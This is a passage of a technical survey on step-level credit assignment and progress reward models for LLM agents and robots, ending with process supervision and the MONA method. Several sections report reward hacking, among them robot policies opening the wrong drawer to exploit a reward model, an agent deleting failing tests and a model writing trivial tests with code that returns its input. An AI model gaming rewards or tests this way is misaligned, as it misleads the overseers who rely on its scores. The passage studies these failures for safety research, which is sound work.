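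Another approach uses implicit reward models, which score text by how much more probable a trained model makes it than a reference model does. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* adapts the idea to agents in a method called iStar. The agent attempts the same task several times, and a verifier or a judge sorts the attempts into better and worse ones. A reward model $\pi_\phi$ trains on pairs of these attempts with the DPO loss. The reward for an action $a_t$ is then

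$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}$$

where $x$ is the task, $o_{1:t}$ is what the agent has observed so far, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent's policy before its latest update. The reward is positive if comparing good and bad attempts has made the action more probable. One number covers the whole turn, including the agent's written reasoning, because separate rewards for every token proved too noisy in long tasks. The method normalizes these rewards across all the steps of the group and adds them to the usual outcome advantage.

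On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded 86.5% of the time when trained with iStar, compared with 77.4% with outcome rewards and 81.5% with PRIME, which scores tokens. On a visual box-pushing puzzle, iStar raised success from 86.3% to 91.7%. These figures are each method's best validation results, averaged over three runs. Since iStar needs only a ranking of attempts, it also works where no program can check the result. In simulated social conversations, it raised agents' goal-completion scores by up to 14% when an agent talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. However, comparisons of complete attempts don't by themselves determine the scores of individual steps.

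### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

When several attempts happen to reach the same state, a developer can compare what the agent did there without restoring anything. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced a method based on this, GiGPO. It first compares whole attempts, as GRPO does. It then looks for states that occur more than once, called anchor states, and compares the actions taken from each. As *State2State* (2026) summarizes it, the advantage of action $a_t$ in attempt $\tau_i$ is

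$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau_i) + \omega A^S(a_t)$$

where $A^E$ compares the whole attempt with the others, $A^S$ compares the action with others from the same state, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the second comparison.

Suppose six of eight attempts at the program repair reach a point where the files are identical. Three then make the bad edit, and one of those passes the test. The other three edit correctly and all pass. The average return from this state is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. Subtracting that average gives the bad edit +0.33 once and −0.67 twice, an average of −0.33, while the good edit gets +0.33 each time. The bad edit is still rewarded in the one attempt that passed by luck, but this comparison isolates the edit's effect much better than comparing whole attempts that differ in many other ways.

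GRPO compares attempts that begin with identical text. GiGPO can also compare attempts with different histories if they reach the same state. According to *STAPO* (2026), it matches structured observations exactly and free text by similarity. GiGPO also discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an action followed by success four steps later has a return of 0.81, while success 20 steps later gives a return of 0.36, so going in circles lowers the return even when the agent eventually succeeds.

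This works well in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which an agent moves between rooms, cupboards and appliances. In the GiGPO experiments there, over 65% of states occurred in more than one attempt. Early in training, more than 20% of the groups had ten or more members. Each task had only eight attempts, so some attempts must have visited the same state repeatedly. As the agent improved, most groups shrank to between six and eight members, which is consistent with each attempt passing through the state about once.

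*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) objects to grouping by state because two states can look alike when the work already done is different. An agent at a cupboard with a washed cup has an easier task than one with a dirty cup, but a short description of the scene may not mention whether the cup is clean. If the two agents act differently because of what they remember, the comparison credits their actions with an advantage that came from earlier steps. The two-server example has the same problem, except that the missing information there is a hidden condition rather than the history. Grouping by full history would prevent the error, but then almost no two states would match.

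In open-ended tasks, states may rarely recur. In the experiments described next, which trained agents on long web searches, the GiGPO variant did worse than plain GRPO with both language models.

### How predictable has the answer become?

For a search agent, a useful action usually turns up evidence. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a frozen copy of the language model from before training. After each tool call, it gives the copy the transcript so far and computes the probability the copy assigns to the correct answer. An action such as opening a document gets credit if it raises that probability by a lot.

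Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls, and let $d_k = 0.1 - \bar\ell_k$. This is a measure of how far the transcript is from giving the answer away. The credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Suppose $d$ starts at 3.0. A search that returns a list of links leaves $d$ unchanged, so it gets a credit of 0. Opening one of the links reduces $d$ to 1.5, which gets a credit of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Halving the distance always gets the same credit, whether $d$ goes from 3.0 to 1.5 or from 0.2 to 0.1. Opening a page that adds nothing gets 0. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of calls, so padding the sequence with extra calls can't increase the total.

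Giving the search 0 is unfair, because the agent couldn't have opened the document without it. The researchers therefore average each call's credit with that of the next two, giving less weight to later calls. If the call after the document adds nothing, the search in the example gets about 0.23 and opening the document gets about 0.28. This averaging gives up the exact cancellation that prevents padding. Looking too far ahead also lowered accuracy on the main benchmark, which fell to 28.9% at the longest setting, below the 30.0% that GRPO reached without step credit.

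Tao and colleagues added the credits to the outcome advantage and trained two models on synthetic questions that required several documents to answer. Average accuracy on four search benchmarks was:

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| GRPO | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| GiGPO variant | 26.5% | 29.7% |
| TRACE | 34.0% | 38.1% |

TRACE beat GRPO on all four benchmarks with both models, even though three of the benchmarks used the live web and training had used a fixed collection of documents. Outcome rewards alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained models, and the step credit added about five points.

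TRACE measures how easily another model could guess the answer from the transcript, which isn't quite the same as the agent's chance of success. An agent might in principle raise this measure by naming many candidate answers in its queries. The policy invariance theorem doesn't protect against this, because TRACE isn't potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero. TRACE also needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of one particular solution would be a reliable guide when an agent has to write a patch across several files, where many different patches could be correct.

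### Asking about each step

The methods so far infer a step's credit from outcomes, or from an answer the developer already knows. A developer can also ask a model whether the step was good. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* with Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They call the method DM-PRM. They didn't train Jev on step labels or adapt it to the tasks, although nobody outside the company that makes it knows what it was trained on.

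After each attempt, Jev receives the task and a log of every action and its result. For each step it answers one question: did this step make progress towards completing the task? If $p_k$ is the probability of "yes" for step $k$, the step's credit is

$$c_k = \frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers for all steps in the eight attempts at that task. The credit, multiplied by a weight $w$, is then added to the advantage from GRPO or another method. In the first round of training on ALFWorld, the average answer was 0.15. Going to a new place averaged 0.48 and actions without any effect averaged 0.06. With a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, these would get credits of about +1.7 and −0.5.

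Such credit is most useful at the start, when an agent rarely succeeds. In the first round on ALFWorld, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 tasks, so the outcomes contained no information about how to do them. The answers still separated useful steps from useless ones. Going somewhere new, opening something or handling an object made up 21% of the steps in these failed attempts, but 93% of the tenth of steps with the highest credit.

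Fan and colleagues added the credit to three methods for training a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The third, GraphGPO, builds a graph of the states the agent visited across its attempts and credits each step by how close it brings the agent to success. The table gives success rates without and with the added credit. The agent had trained only in the seen rooms.

| Method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
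|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The gains are largest for GRPO, which has no step credit designed for agents, and are smaller and less consistent for the other two methods. For example, adding the credit to GiGPO lowered success on two-object household tasks in seen rooms from 81.1% to 67.8%. With GRPO, the added credit reduced the share of the trained agent's steps that returned to a place it had already visited from 43% to 24%, and raised the share that went somewhere new from 14% to 38%. Asking the questions cost less than $20 per ALFWorld training run and took under 2% of the time.

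### Why shopping needed a different baseline

The same formula failed on WebShop, where an agent succeeds only if it finds a product that matches an instruction, selects options such as size and colour, and buys it. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong thing, so Jev gave purchases an average of 0.08, while searches got 0.46 and returning to the search page got 0.47. Subtracting the overall average of 0.20 gave searching positive credit and buying negative credit. In a pilot run, attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds of training.

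DM-PRM credits each action only for its own score and ignores the later reward that a purchase makes possible. An agent that maximizes this credit would keep choosing whichever action the judge scores highest at the moment.

Fan and colleagues therefore compared each step only with steps of the same kind, purchases with purchases and searches with searches. The credits for each kind then add up to zero, so buying the right product gets positive credit and buying the wrong one gets negative credit, but buying in general is neither encouraged nor discouraged. Because this baseline depends on the action, it changes the average gradient. This is deliberate, since it removes the judge's preference for searching, and the agent learns when to buy from the outcome reward instead. Fan and colleagues also reduced the weight $w$ from 1 to 0.3, because at full weight the agent learned to put off buying.

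A developer can spot the problem before training by checking whether the actions that complete a task score above or below average. But someone has to run that check, define the kinds of action and write a suitable question. For WebShop, the researchers chose among four wordings by testing them on scripted episodes in which they knew which steps were right. They therefore used some step labels to design the question, although the method needs none for training.

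### What the judge knew

The log Jev receives ends with a line showing whether the attempt succeeded. Its answers therefore partly assign credit or blame to the steps for a known outcome, and they don't show that Jev could have recognized a good step before the outcome was known. On ALFWorld, the outcome seems to have had limited influence. It explained 7% of the variation in the answers, while the kind of step explained 39%. Actions that had no effect scored equally low in successful and failed attempts.

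There is no such check for WebShop, where Jev is explicitly told in the question to use the outcome: if the purchase matched the instruction, the product was the right one to open. In one pair of attempts at the same task, opening the product and buying it both scored above 0.9 in the successful attempt and below 0.1 in the failed one. Using the outcome is legitimate in training, when it is already known, but it means the scores couldn't guide an agent that is still working.

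The WebShop result also needs correcting because the training and test goals overlap. In the standard set-up, which other papers also use, about 91% of the test goals appear in training. When Fan and colleagues kept the test goals separate, DM-PRM raised success from 69.2% to 77.0%, a gain of 7.8 points instead of 13.1. Each of these success rates comes from a single training run.

To test whether any step credit would have worked, they replaced Jev with a simple rule that gave 1 to every valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step with the same result, and 0 to the rest. After 60 rounds of training, success in seen rooms was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with GRPO alone and 72.1% with Jev. The agent had learned to satisfy the rule by looking around and checking what it was carrying. This is strong evidence against that rule, but the question to Jev contained more guidance,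 including a list of useful moves such as going to places the agent hadn't searched yet. A rule that rewarded new places would have been a tougher comparison.

The paper's title overstates what a study of two simulated environments and one small policy can show. Its experiments do show that a general-purpose model can assign useful credit to individual steps with few resources when the tasks are simple enough to judge from a log.

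### Better recovery without better steps

Because outcome rewards assign credit so crudely, agents trained on them might choose individual actions badly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* by comparing a language model before and after GRPO training in the same situations. They drew half the situations from each model's attempts, sampled 16 actions from each model in every situation, and compared the actions' average quality.

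They used two tasks where they could measure the quality of a single action. FrozenLake is a small grid with holes in the ice, and a program can calculate the exact value of each move if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. DeepCoder-MT is a multi-turn programming task, and they scored the code at each step by the share of tests it passed.

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| States in which the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
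| The same, just after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success when continuing after an error, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success when continuing after an error, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained agents completed more tasks, but in most situations their next action was no better than the untrained model's. Their advantage appeared late in long attempts and after mistakes, which the researchers created by inserting a wrong action. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.10.

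The programming scores may understate what the agents learned, because an early version that passes few tests can still reveal what is wrong. The FrozenLake values don't have this weakness, since they take all later moves into account. But they assume perfect play afterwards, and the best move for a perfect player isn't always the best for an agent that makes mistakes.

This can happen in the program repair example because the outcome reward doesn't penalize a bad edit that the agent later fixes. Training can therefore raise the chance of success after the edit without making the edit any rarer. Learning to recover from mistakes is less useful than learning to avoid them when turns are limited. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained agents' lead shrank with fewer turns, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. Skill at recovery also doesn't help when a mistake is permanent, as it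 can be with payments or databases.

Better step credit helped on FrozenLake. Rewarding moves by their exact values made performance much steadier across different turn limits, especially tight ones, and so did GiGPO. But nobody has exact values for realistic tasks, so on BFCL, a test in which an agent completes tasks by calling software functions, Zhu and colleagues used GiGPO and PPO with its learned value network instead. Neither did better than GRPO when few turns were allowed. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a judge like the one in DM-PRM.

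Zhu and colleagues' own remedy is to leave out the step rewards and vary the number of turns the agent may use during training. An agent that sometimes has only a few turns can't rely on fixing its mistakes later. They report that this improved success across turn limits and reduced the decline in the quality of individual steps.

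## How do reward models score a robot's progress?

A robot putting a cup on a shelf leaves mainly camera footage, whereas a software agent leaves a log of what each command did. A progress model for robots takes an instruction and the video so far, and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. (In earlier sections, "progress" instead meant a change in the chance of success.) Developers can reward the robot when this estimate rises, or use the estimate to detect stalled attempts or filter out poor demonstrations before training.

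### Elapsed time as a label

Training such a model takes a progress label for every frame, and labelling millions of frames by hand is expensive. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey from July 2026, describe temporal order as the most common source of automatic labels. In its simplest form, the label for the frame at time $t$ in a video of length $T$ is

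$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

Labeling progress by the fraction of time elapsed suits a smooth demonstration by an expert. If the robot grasps a cup after 4 seconds, has carried it halfway to the shelf after 8 and puts it down after 12, the labels at those moments are 0.33, 0.67 and 1. These are reasonable measures of how much of the task it has done.

Now suppose the robot drops the cup halfway, fumbles for it and starts again, taking 24 seconds in all.

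| Time | What has just happened | Elapsed-time label | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | Grasped the cup | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 8 s | Carried it halfway | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 9 s | Dropped it back on the table | 0.38 | 0 |
| 16 s | Grasped it again | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 20 s | Carried it halfway again | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 24 s | Put it on the shelf | 1 | 1 |

The label keeps rising when the robot drops the cup and during the seven seconds of fumbling. Holding the cup is labeled 0.17 the first time and 0.67 the second. If the robot had stopped trying after the drop, the video would have ended at 9 seconds and the cup on the table would have been labeled 1. Developers therefore usually leave failed attempts out or label them 0 throughout.

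Real robots pause and make mistakes. *Event2Reward* (2026) includes a recording of a robot that takes 26.4 seconds and repeated attempts to pick up a fork. *Grana* (2026) describes a robot that loses a screw during an assembly but still picks up the drill and carries it to the empty hole. The robot keeps moving for 19 seconds, but *Grana*'s progress label stays at 6/9 and rises to 7/9 only as the robot recovers the screw and inserts it.

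*ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides each demonstration into subtasks, gives each subtask a share of the progress, and spreads that share over the subtask according to how much the picture changes. A robot therefore gains almost no progress while it waits. But the label only adds up changes, so it can't fall, and even dropping a cup counts as progress because it changes the picture.

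### Robometer

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, kept the elapsed-time label for good demonstrations and found other ways to learn from bad attempts. Their model, released in March 2026, starts from a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images or video) with 4 billion parameters. They train it to produce three outputs:

1. After each of eight frames sampled from a video, it estimates progress using only the frames so far. For expert demonstrations, the target is $t/T$.
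2. At each frame, it also estimates whether the task is complete. The target is 1 for the last frame of a successful video and 0 before that.
3. Given two videos and one instruction, it predicts which video carries out the instruction better.

The training loss is the sum of the losses for the three outputs. The comparison has its own output, whereas the clip comparisons in an earlier section added up step scores. Training on comparisons can therefore improve the progress estimates only by changing the network that both outputs share.

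The comparisons let the model learn from failures that have no progress labels. Some pair a demonstration with a real failed attempt at the same task. Others include a video of a different task, for which the progress target is 0 throughout. For a third kind, the researchers play part of a demonstration backwards and make the progress targets fall. The training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people.

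Robometer was tested on 976 new trajectories from three institutions to measure how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, which means it put 82% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. The best competing model, which comes from *RoboReward* (2026) and grades attempts from 1 to 5, scored 0.50.

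Removing parts of the training shows where the improvement comes from.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts (tau) | Score gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Removing the comparison loss makes the model much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones, but barely changes the correlation with time, the usual test of a progress model. A model that output only the elapsed time, without using the images, would score a perfect 1 on that test.

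Liang and colleagues also used Robometer's scores to train a real robot arm by reinforcement learning. Success on a simple task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% using RoboReward. Success on a two-stage task rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. Robometer determined when each attempt was over, so a person only had to reset the scene. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 85% and 55% represent 17 and 11 successes.

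### Progress without reward training

The July survey sorts progress models by how they produce their scores. It places Robometer among the models that developers fine-tune to predict progress, and TOPReward among the methods that use an existing model unchanged. (Its other groups learn from the order of frames or from comparisons, or have a language model write the reward as a program.)

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, give a vision-language model the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task. They then read off the probability that the model's next word is "True":

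$$r_t = \log P(\text{"True"} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Repeating this for increasingly long portions of the video gives a progress curve. An earlier method, GVL, had the model write a percentage for each frame, which open models do badly. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation with time on 497 successful videos was 0.32 for GVL and 0.94 for TOPReward. Robometer reached 0.86.

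TOPReward's score depends strongly on the instruction, so it doesn't simply measure elapsed time. On 150 successful videos, the average log-probability was −1.68 (equivalent to a probability of about 19%) with the right instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with a wrong one. TOPReward also separated successful from failed attempts slightly better than Robometer did.

Chen and colleagues then used the scores in imitation learning, giving more weight to the moments in a demonstration when progress rose fastest. Over six tasks with ten trials each, partial-success scores totalled 40.7 out of 60, compared with 28.7 for ordinary imitation.

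The method is very sensitive to the question's format. Putting the same question in a chat format cut the correlation from 0.95 to 0.50. This may help explain why the two papers conflict. In the Robometer tests, TOPReward's correlation with time was only 0.40 and Robometer's was 0.94, the reverse of the ranking above. The papers also used different videos, and each method scored higher on its own team's benchmark.

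### Mistakes and recovery

Testing whether a model notices setbacks requires videos that contain them. In October 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues released a dataset for this, ReSTEP, in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. It contains 3,156 recordings of one type of robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. All end in success, but 263 include a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object, and annotations mark the frames where it happens.

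The team's progress labels rise steadily within each stage and fall during a mistake. If progress was rising by $\alpha$ per frame and had reached $v$ when a mistake of $L$ frames began, the label falls in each of those frames by

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

After the mistake, the label rises at whatever rate will reach the end of the stage on time. It never falls faster than it was rising before the mistake. A mistake that undoes ten seconds of work in one second lowers the label by only one second's worth of progress, so these labels show when a setback happens more accurately than how large it is.

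Wang and colleagues trained a model called REMORA on these labels. It keeps a memory of earlier frames, because a hand above a basket may be about to put a bottle down or may have just done so. It also predicts a probability for each of 201 progress levels. When two stages seem likely, an average would fall between them, so REMORA instead chooses the likely level closest to its previous estimate.

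| Task | Model | Average error | Rank correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | REMORA | 1.1 points | 0.999 |
| Parcels | SARM | 1.8 points | 0.988 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 3.3 points | 0.959 |
| Bottles | SARM | 3.5 points | 0.978 |

Errors are in percentage points of progress. SARM, an earlier model that also uses task stages, was trained on the same labels. REMORA's estimates were much smoother, but on the bottle recordings its average error was only slightly lower than SARM's, and SARM ordered the frames better. The bottle results matter more for recovery because 25 of the 120 bottle test recordings contain a mistake, compared with one of the 196 parcel recordings. The test is small, and the averages include frames where nothing went wrong.

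*RoboValue* (2026), another benchmark from October, found that some models lower their scores when a mistake happens but raise them again while the problem remains. Robometer recognized successful recoveries better than the model it was compared with, but in one failed recovery its score rose both during the original mistake and at the end.

### Measuring against a demonstration

An instruction doesn't specify how much each part of a task should count. Reaching for a drawer could be 20% of closing it or 60%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, a report from November 2026, have the user supply a scale: a few images from one demonstration, each with a progress value. The model compares the current frame with these images and assigns a weight $\pi_i$ to each image's value $p_i$. Its estimate is

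$$\hat p_t = \sum_i \pi_i\, p_i$$

If a frame gets a weight of 0.7 for the image at 33% progress and 0.3 for the one at 66%, its estimated progress is the weighted average, 43%. In one test on closing a drawer, changing the middle image's progress value from 20% to 60% moved the estimate for the same frame from 20.3% to 59.9%.

Yuheng trained on 16,321 trajectories, about 1/65 as many as Robometer. Other AI models labelled the frames using a written description of each task's stages, so the progress labels can stay level or fall. The team's benchmark covers 1,101 attempts at 90 new tasks, 60% of which failed. The agreement score in the table averages three measures: how often a model correctly orders two frames from the same video, how often it correctly orders frames from different videos, and how often its final estimate falls in the correct third of the scale.

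| Model | Agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Yuheng, 27 billion parameters | 75.7% | 9.8 points |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5% | 12.0 points |
| Yuheng, 4 billion parameters | 73.3% | 11.3 points |
| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | 63.5% | 22.9 points |
| Yuheng with elapsed-time labels, 4 billion parameters | 62.7% | 21.9 points |

In one video, a robot lifts a fork and then drops it outside a box. The larger Yuheng model's progress estimate falls from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's estimate rises to 71%.

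The comparison with Robometer favours Yuheng, which receives the reference images and was trained on the same style of labels as the benchmark uses. The last row of the table is more informative because it shows that, with elapsed-time labels, the reference images alone gave Yuheng no advantage over Robometer. Part of the ten-point gain from better labels may come from broader training data, because the elapsed-time version could learn only from successful videos.

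Yuheng scores each frame without the earlier ones, so it can respond to a drop immediately. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the first and second picks in a repeated task can look almost the same, so telling them apart requires memory. Liu and colleagues propose using Yuheng's scores for reinforcement learning but don't test this. Their proposed reward has the form of potential-based shaping, plus a bonus when the model's own estimate passes a threshold. That bonus can reward a false success, which the policy invariance theorem doesn't prevent.

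### What a camera shows and hides

Progress is often easier to see in physical tasks than in written reasoning. A cup on a shelf looks different from a cup on the floor, whereas a false line in a proof can look much like a true one. Developers can also make a rough example of failure by playing a video of a success backwards, although Wang and colleagues warn that the reversed video may show something physically impossible.

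Other important facts don't appear in the camera image. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or how firm a grip is, so it may miss a failing grasp until the object moves. The camera may also be in the wrong place. *RoboReward* describes a run in which Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a robot 5 out of 5 for placing a toy monkey that was still hanging above a towel. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to another robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

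In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. None signalled when the decisive camera view was missing. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose among them or filter data, but scores given during an attempt still followed the course of the video more closely than the state of the task.

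Robots also lack an easy way to check progress. A simulator can compute exactly how far a drawer is open, but on a real robot someone has to install a sensor, watch the attempt or rely on a reward model. Large models may be too slow to query at every movement.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Robot policies exploit these rewards too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on an existing vision-language model's scores earned more and more reward but never completed its assembly task. A developer would notice this immediately by checking the success rate.

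Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that is harder to notice. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. An 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had the same fault as Robometer.

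The trained policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little. It scored successes above failures involving the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

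Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula from an earlier section for the best policy under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$. For an outcome with score $r$, it gives

$$\text{new frequency} \propto \text{old frequency} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

Suppose successes score 0.6, wrong-drawer failures 0.55 and other failures 0.1, with $\beta = 0.5$. If they start at 17%, 14% and 69% of attempts, they end at about 31%, 23% and 46%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score below successes, because they score far above the other failures, which initially make up most attempts.

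This calculation needs only attempts by the untrained policy, so a developer can do it before training. The researchers used it to predict which of three arrangements of cubes would lead a stacking robot to exploit Robometer. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two, training eliminated such mistakes.

They fix this by redrawing each video with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then scoring it again. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress, because that drawer hasn't moved in the redrawn video. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. The fix needs no labels, but it requires a way to redraw the scene, which is much easier in a simulator than with real robot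 footage.

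## Does rewarding steps instead of outcomes make training safer?

Most of the methods so far score steps to get better results. Some safety researchers want step rewards because they hope that an AI system rewarded for steps people understand and approve of will have no incentive to reach a high score by harmful means.

### The case for supervising process

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organization Ought argue that rewarding steps makes training safer than rewarding outcomes. They define a process-based system as one in which people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts to whatever improves the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare the process-based approach to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they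 understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

The safety argument for rewarding steps is that measures of success are imperfect and can reward results that only seem good. Training on such a score will eventually teach a capable system to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that raises the score more easily than doing its job. Judging steps in advance avoids this because training doesn't use the final score. For example, a company could train an AI business adviser on a supervisor's judgement of its advice before anyone acts on it, instead of on the profits that follow. Judging in advance also works for questions such as the long-term effects of a policy, where the outcome arrives too late to train on.

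Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers will be strongly tempted to reward outcomes. Training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve that measure, and in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. One reader of Ought's post replied that developers might do better to use their limited human supervision to specify the outcome more carefully.

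Lightman and colleagues also consider step labels safer, because they directly reward reasoning that people endorse. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, makes the same argument. The team's PRM chose more right answers than their outcome model did. They call this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. But the team only used the PRM to choose among finished solutions and never trained the language model on its scores, so the results can't show whether such training is safe. Uesato and colleagues did find more reasoning errors in a model trained only on final answers, but a careless error is different from a strategy that exploits the reward.

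### Approval and contribution

A step can score highly because a person approves of it, or because it makes a good final score more likely. The human labels in PRM800K mostly measure approval, while Math-Shepherd's labels, which come from sampled continuations, measure contribution to the outcome. The difference matters when a step is both undesirable and effective. Suppose the program-repair agent has a 0.5 chance of passing and deletes the failing tests. A person who understood this step would reject it, but every continuation now passes, so the step gets a value label of 1 and a progress score of +0.5, the highest possible from that state.

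Both kinds of training have been called process supervision. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked on the distinction, says some people once used the term for training in which each step depends only on its own approval. He says it now usually means rewarding steps but still maximizing the sum of those rewards. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, recalls needing many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to work out what another researcher meant by the term.

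Training an agent to maximize the sum of its step rewards causes problems even if people score every step. An early step gets credit for any later reward it makes possible, so the agent learns steps that people approve and that also set up a high score later, by whatever means.

### Cutting off credit from later results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that achieves

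$$\max_a \Big( r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \Big)$$

while MONA looks for the action that achieves

$$\max_a \big( r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The formula no longer includes the expected sum of later rewards. This is the same as adding the approval to the reward and setting $\gamma = 0$. In practice, the researchers train on one-step episodes cut from each trajectory.

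The overseer may ask the agent to explain its action, or spend weeks researching the likely consequences, but must not base approval on what happens afterwards. This rules out labels like Math-Shepherd's.

Lindner points out that ordinary training on single responses already works much like this, because the episode ends after one action. MONA extends the idea to tasks with many steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and approval, but not later rewards. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

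### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but it wasn't instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of those tests it passed, and counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

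An agent can therefore gain by writing tests that are correct but trivial. With that weighting and otherwise invented numbers, the two methods would compare the options like this:

| Tests | Grade | Share passed by the code | Total reward (ordinary) | Reward for writing the tests (MONA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1 | 0.07 + 1 = 1.07 | 0.07 |

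The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, it answered a sorting problem by testing the same already sorted list ten times and writing code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern held across ten training runs of each method.

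Because the feedback was identical, the result is good evidence that credit from later rewards caused the trivial tests. But the result depends on the grader, since MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests if trivial ones had earned the same grade. Lindner told Filan that the grader probably favoured broader tests without being instructed to, which he considers a fair imitation of a human overseer who finds ten identical tests odd.

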